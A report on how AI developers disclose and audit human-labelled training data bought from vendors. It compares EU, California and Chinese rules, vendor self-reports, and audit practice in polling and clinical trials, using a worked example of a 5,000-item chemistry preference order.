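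The interviews help explain why. Completed FactSheets are often public and searchable, so many vendors treated them as advertisements, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Detailed answers could also help competitors or expose the company to legal claims, and vendors were unsure how officials would interpret them. Officials' priorities also varied. One thought constantly about training data, while a finance specialist cared only about whether the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a vague answer is usually enough.

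The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered at its meetings, so they had no obvious reason to make the form look bad. The scores measure how much information an answer contains, not whether it is true. The criteria were not written for this form, which could have lowered some scores unfairly. But the FactSheet includes questions on training data and performance, so vendors who left these out ignored a direct question.

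A data vendor would have at least as much reason to be vague on a public form, but it could be more open with a buyer under a confidentiality agreement. The FactSheet study is therefore stronger evidence against public self-reports than against asking vendors for the same information in private.

### The case for voluntary standards

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet fails as a complete assessment but can start a useful conversation, and they do not conclude that governments should abandon it. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". That answer has little detail, but an official can now ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist in one city described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them as a "gotcha". A strict rule with penalties might have produced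 a more guarded reply.

The same approach could work well for an AI developer, which has engineers who can recognise an evasive answer and may account for a large share of the vendor's revenue. If the vendor states in a datasheet that reviewers checked every label, the developer can ask how many they changed and withhold the next order until it finds out. A small town has neither advantage. Members of the public have no contact with the vendor, so they cannot follow up on a vague answer.

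Some companies also find that openness helps them sell. A vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that, in his experience with state and local government, sharing more led to better opportunities. Similarly, IBM researcher Heiko Ludwig said in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* that the company's pitch to customers has always been "Here is how the sausage is made". Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high in the 2025 index as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want such information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model.

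This incentive may be weaker for human-made data. IBM could be open about its data workers without losing anything, because it had hired none for the model. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, but it earned only two of the twelve points on how it acquired data.

Public ratings can lead companies to disclose more, at least for a while. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between the first and second editions of the transparency index. No law required developers to answer, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Several companies clarified for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data.

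But the same edition listed data labour among the subjects on which most developers remained secretive. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report then fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy.

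There are also good reasons not to require every detail. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want researchers to report annotators' age, gender and political views when the task is subjective, but warn that this should not pressure anyone into collecting sensitive data they do not need. A voluntary standard lets a vendor omit a characteristic that would identify a worker, such as its only Norwegian chemist. But it also lets the vendor omit how many of the other chemists failed the test, and readers cannot tell which omission protects a worker.

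## What do laws require developers to disclose about bought data?

None of the main rules in the European Union, California and China requires a developer to publish how a vendor recruited its workers or checked their work. Such a requirement could stop developers from leaving out whatever they would rather hide. Regulators can ask for more than the public sees, but they still depend largely on what the developer knows, because nearly all the duties under these rules fall on the developer and not on the vendor.

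### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The duty applies to models that developers have put on the EU market since 2 August 2025, including free and open-source ones. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

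The summary must cover every stage of training, including the later stages that use preference data. A developer could report data from a vendor in either of two places.

One section of the summary covers private datasets from third parties, such as data brokers. The developer has to name the main datasets only if they are already publicly known. It can describe the rest in general terms, such as whether they contain text or images, which languages they are in, and whether they include personal or copyrighted material. So if a confidentiality agreement keeps a dataset from becoming publicly known, the developer doesn't have to name it.

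The other is a section called "Other sources of data". Its examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" ("provider" is the Act's word for the developer), so the chemistry order appears to belong here. The developer ticks a box to say it used such sources, then describes them in its own words. The template has no field for the vendor's name, the number of workers, the entry test or the share of work that reviewers rejected.

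The Commission left out such details partly to protect trade secrets, including how developers curate their data. It also designed the summary mainly for people who want to exercise legal rights, such as authors who suspect that a developer has copied their books. But it also expects the summary to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, and they would need to know something about the workers to do that. The template asks for demographic characteristics only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide. A developer whose vendor never revealed where the chemists lived can leave this field empty.

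The template's measures of size also suit web pages better than human judgements. If the order contains 5,000 comparisons of 1,500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), it totals 7.5 million tokens. The template's top range for text starts at 10 trillion, more than a million times that amount. Yet preference data can affect a chatbot's behaviour far more than their volume suggests.

Developers must also report synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated, even if another company produced it for them. If the chemists secretly copied a chatbot's choices, the developer would unknowingly misreport those choices as human.

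### What companies have published

Compliance started slowly. In December 2025, the campaign group Open Future looked at what the developers of three leading models had published. The relevant passages were only a few sentences long, and Open Future reprinted them in full in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

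The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of those researchers work, reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), five days after enforcement began. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the threat of fines probably helped. For example, in August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and the tracker now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

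The tracker lists another 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one, although the lab calls this a preliminary assessment. The lab also reports, citing the news site Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

The summaries contain little about data workers. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes under "Other sources" that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve the model on many tasks, and that experienced professionals made data representing real office work. OpenAI discloses slightly more here than in the o3 system card's sentence about human trainers, because it confirms that vendors were involved, but it does not name them or mention any checks on their work.

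OpenAI's description of its text data is so general that it could apply to almost any model. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* contains the same sentence, with only the model's name different. A reader could not tell from that sentence whether OpenAI had changed all its vendors between the two models.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret. It includes preference data in its general description of the model's text and images, but under "Other sources" it mentions only physical texts that Anthropic acquired. Anthropic may have reported its vendors' data as private datasets from third parties, which the summary describes in one sentence as "covering diverse domains and content types". The template allows this because a developer may choose the most relevant section for a dataset that fits several.

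Some or all of the preference data could also have come from users or from other AI models. But according to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, "human reviewers" evaluate the models' answers. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's report, lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". Unless Anthropic has stopped using such services, its legally required summary is less informative on this point than a document it published voluntarily a year earlier.

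Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image model mentions data "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". "Curated and enriched" could mean anything from writing captions to deleting bad pictures. "Networks" might mean that subcontractors were involved, or only that Meta used several vendors.

The AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries from A+ to F, checking up to 242 points. Every OpenAI summary it has graded received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's received similar grades. Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ for both with one of its summaries, so a developer can be informative while using the template. But the lab's criteria follow the template, and even a summary with top marks can omit recruitment and quality control.

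### What European regulators can see

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public cannot see. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, including where the training data came from, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its Model Documentation Form, a developer must describe the methods and resources it used to annotate data. No other European rule now in force comes as close to covering recruitment and quality control.

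A developer could meet this requirement with a line about "trained annotators at a specialist vendor", or it could describe the entry test, the instructions and the share of labels that reviewers changed. The AI Office can ask for more if the answer is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their public summaries that they have signed the code. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that has not signed must still document its data but need not use the form.

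Regulators can also compare the confidential documentation with the public summary. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), advises developers to make sure their documents are complete and consistent with one another. If a developer's confidential form described a large annotation project that its public summary left out, the AI Office could ask why.

Companies that build products on a model receive less information than the regulator. The developer must tell them the data's type, origin and curation methods, but not how it obtained and selected the data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

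These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with the same maximum fine. They do not require a vendor to give the developer any information, so a developer that never found out how the vendor chose its chemists cannot report it on the form.

### Stricter duties for high-risk systems, but not yet

Article 10 of the AI Act goes further, but it covers only high-risk systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Being powerful does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk, so Article 10 would not normally cover the chemistry order.

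Developers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for managing their training and test data. The article specifically mentions:

- how the data were collected and where they came from
- annotation, labelling and cleaning
- assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- possible biases, and gaps in the data

The third item comes close to legally requiring developers to consider validity. For example, a developer that buys ratings of job applications to train a hiring tool would have to consider whether the ratings measure suitability for the job or only the raters' taste for a certain writing style. The developer would struggle to do this well without knowing who the raters were.

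The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. "Representative" refers to the people on whom the system will be used, so a varied set of applications could meet this requirement even if the vendor recruited every rater from the same city.

The developer must record all this, including its labelling procedures, in technical documentation. National authorities and the independent bodies that certify some of these systems can inspect the documentation, but the public cannot.

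Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

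A less prominent rule, in Article 25, could matter more to buyers of data. The developer of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for that system. The agreement must specify the information and help the developer needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendment made breaches punishable by fines.

Annotation is plausibly a "service" under this rule, but the list does not mention datasets, and courts have not settled the question. If annotation counts, a developer and its vendor would have to agree in writing on what the vendor discloses. The rule does not expressly cover the vendor's subcontractors, so the developer would need to ask for information about them. Article 25 will apply from the same dates as Article 10.

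### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post documentation on their websites about the data behind any generative AI system that Californians can use. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, quotes a federal court's description of it as a "high-level summary" on twelve topics. Five of them concern bought data most directly:

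- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- what types of label they contain
- when the data were collected
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why

The law covers fine-tuning and testing as well as the first stage of training. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security, the operation of aircraft, or national defence.

Two details in the wording could let a developer avoid disclosing a vendor's role. The developer must describe the sources *or* owners of its datasets, and a buyer often owns the data it commissioned. (Appen, for example, treats the customer as the copyright owner.) The buyer could arguably name itself instead of the vendor. The question about cleaning covers only what the developer did, so if the vendor discarded a third of the items before delivery, the developer could truthfully leave that out.

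The first statements contain few specifics. PYMNTS compared Anthropic's statement with another developer's and found that neither named a dataset or a source. Both used broad categories such as "human-generated training data". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) counts data the company commissioned among its "proprietary datasets" without mentioning who made that data. Meta writes that it bought or licensed some datasets from third parties, and that labels might include "human ratings".

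In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the AI critic Tyler Johnston suspects from the style and layout of Anthropic's statement that a chatbot wrote it. He takes this as a sign that the company and its peers do not treat the law seriously. The sources missing from the statement are better evidence for his complaint than its style, because a chatbot could write an informative statement if someone gave it the facts.

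xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, wants the courts to strike the law down. It sued in December 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that its datasets are valuable because competitors do not know what is in them. It also relies on several constitutional rights, including free speech, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains.

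On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's training data law, AB 2013, while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed. California's attorney general replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law, said on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that it expected the appeal court's opinion before the end of the year.

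The strength of xAI's objection depends on how much detail the law requires. A competitor could learn almost nothing from other developers' published statements. If the courts decided that these statements are adequate, xAI could publish a similar one with little risk to its trade secrets. If they decided that developers must name each source, xAI's trade secret argument would be stronger, but the law would also be more useful to anyone who wants to know which vendors a developer used.

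AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. The attorney general would first have to show that a vague statement violates AB 2013, which requires only a high-level summary.

### China requires training and sample checks

Chinese rules deal with annotation more directly than the European and Californian ones, which mainly require developers to describe what they did. Article 8 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires developers to write clear annotation rules, train the annotators, assess the quality of their work and check a sample of it for accuracy. The measures have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China.

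A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee added that developers should test annotators before letting them work, retest them regularly and suspend those who fall short. No one should both annotate and review a given task, and annotators should have enough time. Someone should check a sample from every batch of ordinary annotations, and a reviewer should approve every item that teaches a model what is unsafe to say.

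National standards on the same subjects followed in November 2025, including one on annotation security. They are formally voluntary, but developers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, which gives them a strong reason to follow the standards.

The developer has to explain its training data only to the authorities. During an inspection, officials can require it to say where the data came from, how much there was and what rules the annotators followed. They can order changes or suspend the service. The public does not see the developer's explanations, so it is difficult to know how closely officials examine the annotation.

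The Interim Measures exempt developers who do not offer their service to the public in China, so a Chinese annotation firm that works only for foreign developers has no duty under Article 8. But Article 8 has no exception for work that a developer sends abroad. If the Kenyan teams managed through WhatsApp groups were labelling data for a public chatbot in China, the chatbot's developer would appear to be responsible for training them.

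These checks should catch careless workers, but they do not fully guarantee validity. The state's main concern is to keep forbidden content out of chatbots, and a label counts as accurate if it follows the developer's annotation rules, even if those rules are poor. Chinese law also does not require anyone to record where a vendor advertised or who failed the entry test.

### One order under six sets of rules

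Suppose a developer orders 5,000 chemistry comparisons from a vendor and uses them to train a chatbot that it offers in Europe, California and China. The vendor's own chemists make 3,000 of them. For the other 2,000, the vendor hires an agency, which finds people through a WhatsApp group and does not test them. The vendor's reviewers change 450 labels. They discard another 1,000 comparisons because the chemists disagreed. The developer receives only the 5,000 rows of data and an invoice.

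The table includes one more law, the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers platforms that use automated systems to monitor or manage paid work, including work done online. These platforms must tell labour authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, what contracts those workers have, and how much they work and earn on average. The platforms must also name the intermediaries they deal with.

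| Rule | Who would learn something | What they should learn about the order | What could stay hidden | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | The public | That people made data for the model | The vendor, the agency, recruitment and all checks | Yes |
| EU documentation for general-purpose models | The AI Office, if it asks | How the developer obtained, annotated and filtered the data | Whatever the vendor did not tell the developer | Yes |
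| Article 10, if the system were high-risk | National authorities and certifiers | Origin, labelling procedures, assumptions and known gaps | The agency and the discards, unless the contract covers them | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | That the developer bought data, and what type of labels they contain | The agency, recruitment and the vendor's own cleaning | Yes, though xAI has challenged it |
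| China's Interim Measures | Chinese regulators, if they ask | The source of the data and the annotation rules | How the agency found people, and who dropped out | Yes |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Labour authorities and workers' representatives | The number of workers, their pay and the agency's name | Everything about the quality of the data | Only where member states have passed the necessary laws |

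The directive is the only one of these rules that expressly requires a company to name its intermediaries. That requirement would apply here only if the vendor is a platform of the kind the directive covers and the people work in the EU, so it would not apply if the agency found them in Kenya. Even in the EU, the information would go to officials who deal with working conditions, and neither the developer nor the AI Office would automatically receive it.

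The AI Office could learn more by asking the developer how it checked the workers' qualifications. The developer would then have to find out from the vendor or admit that it did not know. But the AI Office would need a reason to ask about that particular order, and the public summary would not provide one.

The 1,000 discarded comparisons are the least likely to be disclosed. Only the vendor knows about them, and current rules don't require it to tell the developer. The developer could demand the figure in its contract. From December 2027, Article 25 might require developers of high-risk systems to reach such an agreement, but a developer that bought the same data for an ordinary chatbot could still choose not to ask.

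## What would an audit have to examine?

A developer that wants to know how a vendor made its data can send in an auditor. ISO's *Market, opinion and social research, including insights and data analytics* (2019), an international standard for research firms, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of determining how far a firm meets a standard's requirements. An auditor therefore needs something to compare a dataset with, and the obvious choice is the buyer's intended use.

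### Auditing the chemistry order

In the earlier order of 5,000 comparisons, the vendor's own chemists made 3,000 and an agency's untested recruits made 2,000. The vendor discarded another 1,000. The developer knows none of this when it hires the auditor.

The auditor and the developer first write down what the labels should measure. If the developer wants to know which answer is chemically correct, the auditor will concentrate on the workers' competence. If it wants to know which explanation students find clearer, the auditor must check how closely the workers resemble students, and a doctorate may be a disadvantage. They should agree on the purpose before looking at the data, or the developer could change it to suit the findings.

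Next, the auditor asks the vendor for the process record, including the advertisements, the entry test and its results, every version of the instructions, the task logs and the payments. The auditor should collect these files before revealing which items the audit will cover, so that the vendor cannot fill gaps in the records for only those items.

The auditor then draws items at random from the delivered file and traces who labelled each one and when, which instructions applied that day, and whether a reviewer changed the label and, if so, what it was before. Two-fifths of the comparisons came from the agency, so even a random sample of ten has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.6¹⁰). If the logs are accurate, the developer will almost certainly learn that the agency exists.

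To confirm who the workers are, the auditor can ask universities to verify their degrees and can check their faces against their identity documents on a video call. But someone who rents out their account can still take the call themselves, so the auditor can also watch the worker do a few new comparisons. If she needs 20 minutes for each but took three minutes on the project, the auditor has reason to ask why.

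Workers also know things that no file contains, such as whether they switched off the monitoring software or asked a chatbot for help. They are unlikely to admit such things in front of a manager. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, including people who left or whom the vendor removed, and talk to them without the vendor present. The vendor must first release them from their confidentiality agreements. Some will still lie, but if several people independently describe the same shortcut, their accounts are hard to dismiss.

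Independent chemists then relabel a sample large enough to detect the error rate the developer cares about. The process record makes this test more useful. Suppose 95 per cent of the labels from the vendor's chemists are right, but 80 per cent of those from the agency's people. Without the record, the developer would learn only that 89 per cent of all labels are right. With it, the developer can keep the 3,000 comparisons from the vendor's chemists and replace the rest.

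Finally, the auditor counts the discarded work. The auditor can't find it by tracing delivered items back, and so has to follow the work forward from the task logs. The logs show 6,000 finished comparisons, but the developer received 5,000. A chemist can examine some of the missing 1,000 to see whether the vendor threw out mistakes or difficult questions.

| Step | What the buyer learns | What may be lost for good |
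|---|---|---|
| Fixing the intended use | Whether the data suit the purpose | How workers would have answered a better question |
| Obtaining the process record | Where the vendor advertised, and who passed the test | Whatever nobody recorded, or the vendor deleted |
| Tracing items | Who made and changed each label, and under which instructions | The original label, if the software overwrote it |
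| Confirming identity | Whether the account holder is real and competent | Who was at the keyboard on a given day |
| Interviewing workers | Shortcuts, skipped training and unclear rules | Reasons that workers have forgotten or will not admit |
| Relabelling a sample | The error rate of each group of workers | What a worker honestly preferred at the time |
| Counting discards | How much is missing, and of what kind | The content of deleted items |

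The right-hand column gets longer with time. An auditor who arrives in the second week of a project can ask workers about yesterday's instructions. A year later, many of those workers will have left or forgotten what they were told.

### Could distress change what raters prefer?

An auditor may also want to know about the raters' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged distress shifts raters' preferences. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse or suicide may come to favour replies that comfort the user first and leave practical advice for later. The distress could come from the rating task itself, or from an earlier job if the vendor moves people from labelling violent content to rating chatbots.

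If distressed raters make a fraction f of the choices, and distress raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the share of all choices that go to that reply rises by f × δ. For example, if f is 20 per cent and δ is 15 percentage points, a share of 50 per cent rises to 53 per cent. Collecting more ratings from people in the same conditions will not correct this shift.

Training can enlarge this small shift. Developers often use a penalty, λ, to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. A model that fitted the ratings perfectly would score the comforting reply about 0.12 higher relative to the other one. Ideal training would then multiply the odds of giving that reply by e^(0.12/λ). If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured f or δ for real preference data.

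The paper also proposes an outside audit that would give a model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. The audit would collect at least five replies to each prompt and measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be concentrated in replies to distressing prompts. A planned pilot would try these measures on three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model.

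The paper reports no results from either the audit or the pilot. Its evidence of distress among data workers is mainly about content moderators, with little about people who rate chatbots. Even a successful pilot would show only that the measures work. A developer may have made its model comforting on purpose, and much of Tulu 3's preference data came from another model's ratings.

An auditor with the vendor's records of timestamps, breaks and earlier assignments could test the cause more directly, by checking whether the same person's choices change during a long session or after a distressing batch. The vendor would have to assign tasks in random order, or a change in the ratings might reflect a change in the tasks. Distress probably matters little when people compare chemistry answers, but the same records could reveal ordinary fatigue.

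### What outside checks on vendors have covered

The best-known outside checks on data vendors concern security or working conditions. After the breach, Mercor brought in security firms and Meta carried out a security review, but neither was checking whether Mercor's experts gave good answers. Some data vendors hold an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers information security. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, has scored platforms such as Appen and Remotasks on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation.

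Runyon, in *Human layer of AI*, recommends that companies map every layer of subcontractors, document how each one protects its workers, and share the cost of audits. The aim is to protect human rights, but a company that mapped its subcontractors would also learn who recruited the people who worked on its data. The Ford Foundation's *Third-party Services and Supply Chain* suggests asking vendors whether they have such a map.

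OpenAI examined the validity of a vendor's product when it reviewed Scale's SWE-Bench Pro. Because the review started from the finished tasks, it could identify broken ones but could not establish what had gone wrong at Scale. Other developers may audit their vendors without publishing the findings.

### What pollsters must reveal

Polling firms also rely on other companies to find people. *Transparency Initiative*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explains a voluntary scheme that AAPOR invited pollsters to join in 2014. An applicant submits two survey reports, and two reviewers check that they contain the required details. AAPOR checks two more reports every two years. It does not judge whether the methods were good.

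The scheme covers outsourced work. A member that hires another company to conduct interviews must ask how that company conducted them, and a member that conducts interviews for a client must tell the client how it did so. The client may still keep the details from the public.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires researchers who release results to disclose the exact questions, where the participants came from, how they were recruited, and who was excluded. Researchers must also disclose if the company that collected the data did not explain its recruitment, or if nobody checked the quality of the data.

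Researchers must provide other details within 30 days of a request, including how interviewers were trained and supervised, and enough figures to calculate what share of the people invited took part. A researcher who cannot supply that share must explain why. The Community Alignment dataset lacks it.

ISO 20252, the standard that defines an audit, adds outside certification. The 2019 edition covers record-keeping, subcontracting, sampling, fieldwork and data processing, and makes a research firm responsible for work it outsources. A firm can be certified for only some kinds of work, so a client should check that the certificate covers what it is buying. Daily Research News Online's *ISO Insight Standard Updated* (2026) reports more than 400 certified agencies. Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* reports that a new edition, published in 2026, includes additions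 on AI and data quality.

### Ten years of invented answers

Op4G, an American company, recruited people for online surveys. In 2014 several people there began selling fabricated answers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026). They paid recruits, whom they called "ants", to pose as genuine participants. They told the ants how to answer the screening questions and how long to spend on each survey, and instructed them to hide their location with a VPN. Op4G and a second company, Slice, billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work. In later years, about 90 per cent of the two companies' revenue came from false data.

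Three men had pleaded guilty by March 2026. Nappo, another former leader of both companies, pleaded guilty in August, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026).

The conspirators often mixed real answers with false ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs", according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the company's data were genuine, but that nobody could say how much of his was. He threw out all his data and collected it again. His main findings held up, although the numbers changed slightly. Another group retracted a study of young adults with cancer even though it could not prove that its data were false.

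Kristen Tripphahn, an executive who joined Op4G in 2022, discovered the fraud after about six months and reported it. The ants' instructions had prepared them for clients' usual tests, such as looking for people who finish too quickly. An auditor who had chosen participants from the payment records and called them might have noticed that some were employees or their relatives. But people who coach false participants may also forge payment records, so the auditor would need to compare those records with bank statements.

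The prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether either company held an ISO certificate, so the case is not evidence that certification failed. But it does show why an auditor should not rely only on files that managers have prepared.

### What drug companies must do when they delegate

Drug companies also outsource much of their data collection, and they need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out international rules for clinical trials. Most of these rules have applied in the EU since July 2025. The company or institution responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, may hand any of its tasks to another firm, but the sponsor remains responsible for the reliability of the data.

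Before the work starts, the sponsor must check that the firm is suitable and put the division of tasks in writing. It must also oversee important work that the firm subcontracts. The contracts must let auditors and regulators visit the premises and read the original records, including those of outside firms. Under similar rules, an AI developer would be responsible for the agency's 2,000 comparisons even if the vendor had never mentioned the agency.

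The guideline also requires anyone who corrects a record to leave the original entry readable, so under the same rule a reviewer could not overwrite a label. The sponsor receives patients' data under codes, and the doctors who ran the trial can trace each code back to a person. Patients learn from the consent form that auditors and regulators may read their medical records.

The sponsor's auditors must be independent of the trial they examine. To protect the audit's independence and value, regulators should not routinely ask for the auditors' reports, although they may if they suspect serious violations. Auditors can presumably be more candid if they do not expect every criticism to reach a regulator.

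### Have these rules worked?

A fair test of the clinical-trial rules would need similar trials run without them, which regulators are unlikely to allow. But researchers have compared ways of monitoring trials. A 2021 Cochrane review led by Katharina Klatte found that monitoring visits aimed at the main risks left about as many serious faults as far more extensive visits did. The finding supports selective auditing, but it does not show what would happen without any monitoring.

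Fraud continues under the rules for clinical trials. Weaver (2026), in *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, reports that a doctor and several research staff were found guilty of falsifying data. Such convictions cannot show how much fraud the rules prevent.

There is evidence, at least for surveys, that disclosure helps people understand errors. Bradley and colleagues could explain part of the error in the Facebook vaccine survey because its methods were public, although publishing them had not made the survey accurate.

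Regulators can reject a drug if the trial data are unreliable, but nobody has to approve an order of chemistry data before an AI developer trains on it. A trial auditor can compare a reported blood pressure with the hospital's file. There is no earlier record of a worker's preference for one AI answer over another, so an auditor can establish who chose the answer but not whether she actually preferred it. Instructions on an AI project may also change within a week, whereas people running a trial follow a written plan and must document any changes to it.

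### Who should see what?

Under AAPOR's code, researchers disclose some facts immediately and others on request, and provide further detail only when a complaint is formally investigated. A similar arrangement could work for AI data.

| Subject | The public | The buyer | An auditor or regulator, in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Their number, and countries and qualifications for large groups | A code on every row, with relevant qualifications | Names, identity checks and payments |
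| Companies | The vendor, and whether it used subcontractors | Every subcontractor and its share of the work | The contracts between them |
| Instructions | What the labels should measure | Every version, with dates | Workers' questions and the answers they received |
| Checks | The share of labels changed and items discarded | Original labels, and reasons for changes and discards | Complete logs |
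| Audit | Who did it, what it covered and the main result | The full report | The evidence behind it |

Outsiders could use the public column to see that one developer had used 28 people and another 3,000, though they could not judge a particular label from it. Competitors could still learn something about a developer's plans from the vendors' names. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing one table a year instead of one for each order.

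A regulator needs access to the confidential column mainly when the buyer, an AI developer, has a reason not to look closely. If only the developer could see the column, it could avoid learning about the agency by leaving the files unopened.

### A contract that creates the record

An auditor can examine only what somebody has kept, so the developer has to ask for the record before work begins. For the chemistry order, the contract could require the vendor to:

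- give every row a worker code, a date and the version of the instructions, using the same codes in its own files
- keep the original label whenever a reviewer changes it, with the reviewer's code and a reason
- keep discarded items and the reasons for discarding them
- report where it advertised, and how many people applied, took the test, passed and left
- name every subcontractor and get the developer's consent before work starts
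- report cheating, and identify all the rows that the worker in question produced
- keep all these records for as long as the developer uses the data

The audit clause should cover premises, records, staff and workers. It should let the auditor choose whom to interview and forbid the vendor from punishing anyone for what they say. Because the developer has no contract with the agency, the vendor must write the same duties into its own agreement with the agency, and the agency must do the same with anyone it passes the work to. Otherwise the developer's right to audit could cover only the vendor.

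The developer should also pay for the extra record-keeping, promise not to identify or hire the workers, and set deadlines that leave time for training. It could hold back part of the fee until the record is complete, but paying only for accepted labels would give the vendor a reason to hide doubtful ones.

### Would audits be worth the trouble?

If the audit takes 150 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $15,000. If the developer paid $15 for each of 5,000 comparisons, the order cost $75,000 and the audit adds 20 per cent to the bill. That is expensive, but an order ten times as large would need samples of about the same size, so the audit would add only about 2 per cent.

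The developer can also audit just a sample of the work. In the earlier example, a vendor saved $20,000 by producing a batch carelessly. If the developer audits one batch in five at random, and the auditor always recognises careless work, the vendor will lose money on average by being careless if getting caught costs it more than $100,000. Losing a large client could easily cost that much. Small buyers have less influence, but several of them could share an audit of a vendor's recruitment and entry tests.

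Workers may reasonably worry about another company seeing their passports. The auditor can inspect documents on the vendor's system without copying them, and report only codes to the developer. Workers can learn what an auditor may see before they sign up, as participants in clinical trials do. Their consent means less if they would lose the job by refusing, so the auditor should ask only for what the task requires, such as a chemist's degree but not her political views.

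Vendors and developers may object that an audit would expose entry tests, gold questions and instructions. A confidentiality agreement reduces this risk, but an auditor who works for many vendors could accumulate as many secrets as Mercor did. Here too, it is safer to inspect the files where they are stored. The auditor can report that the gold questions were too easy without revealing them. The drawback of keeping the evidence confidential is that outsiders have to trust the auditor's judgement.

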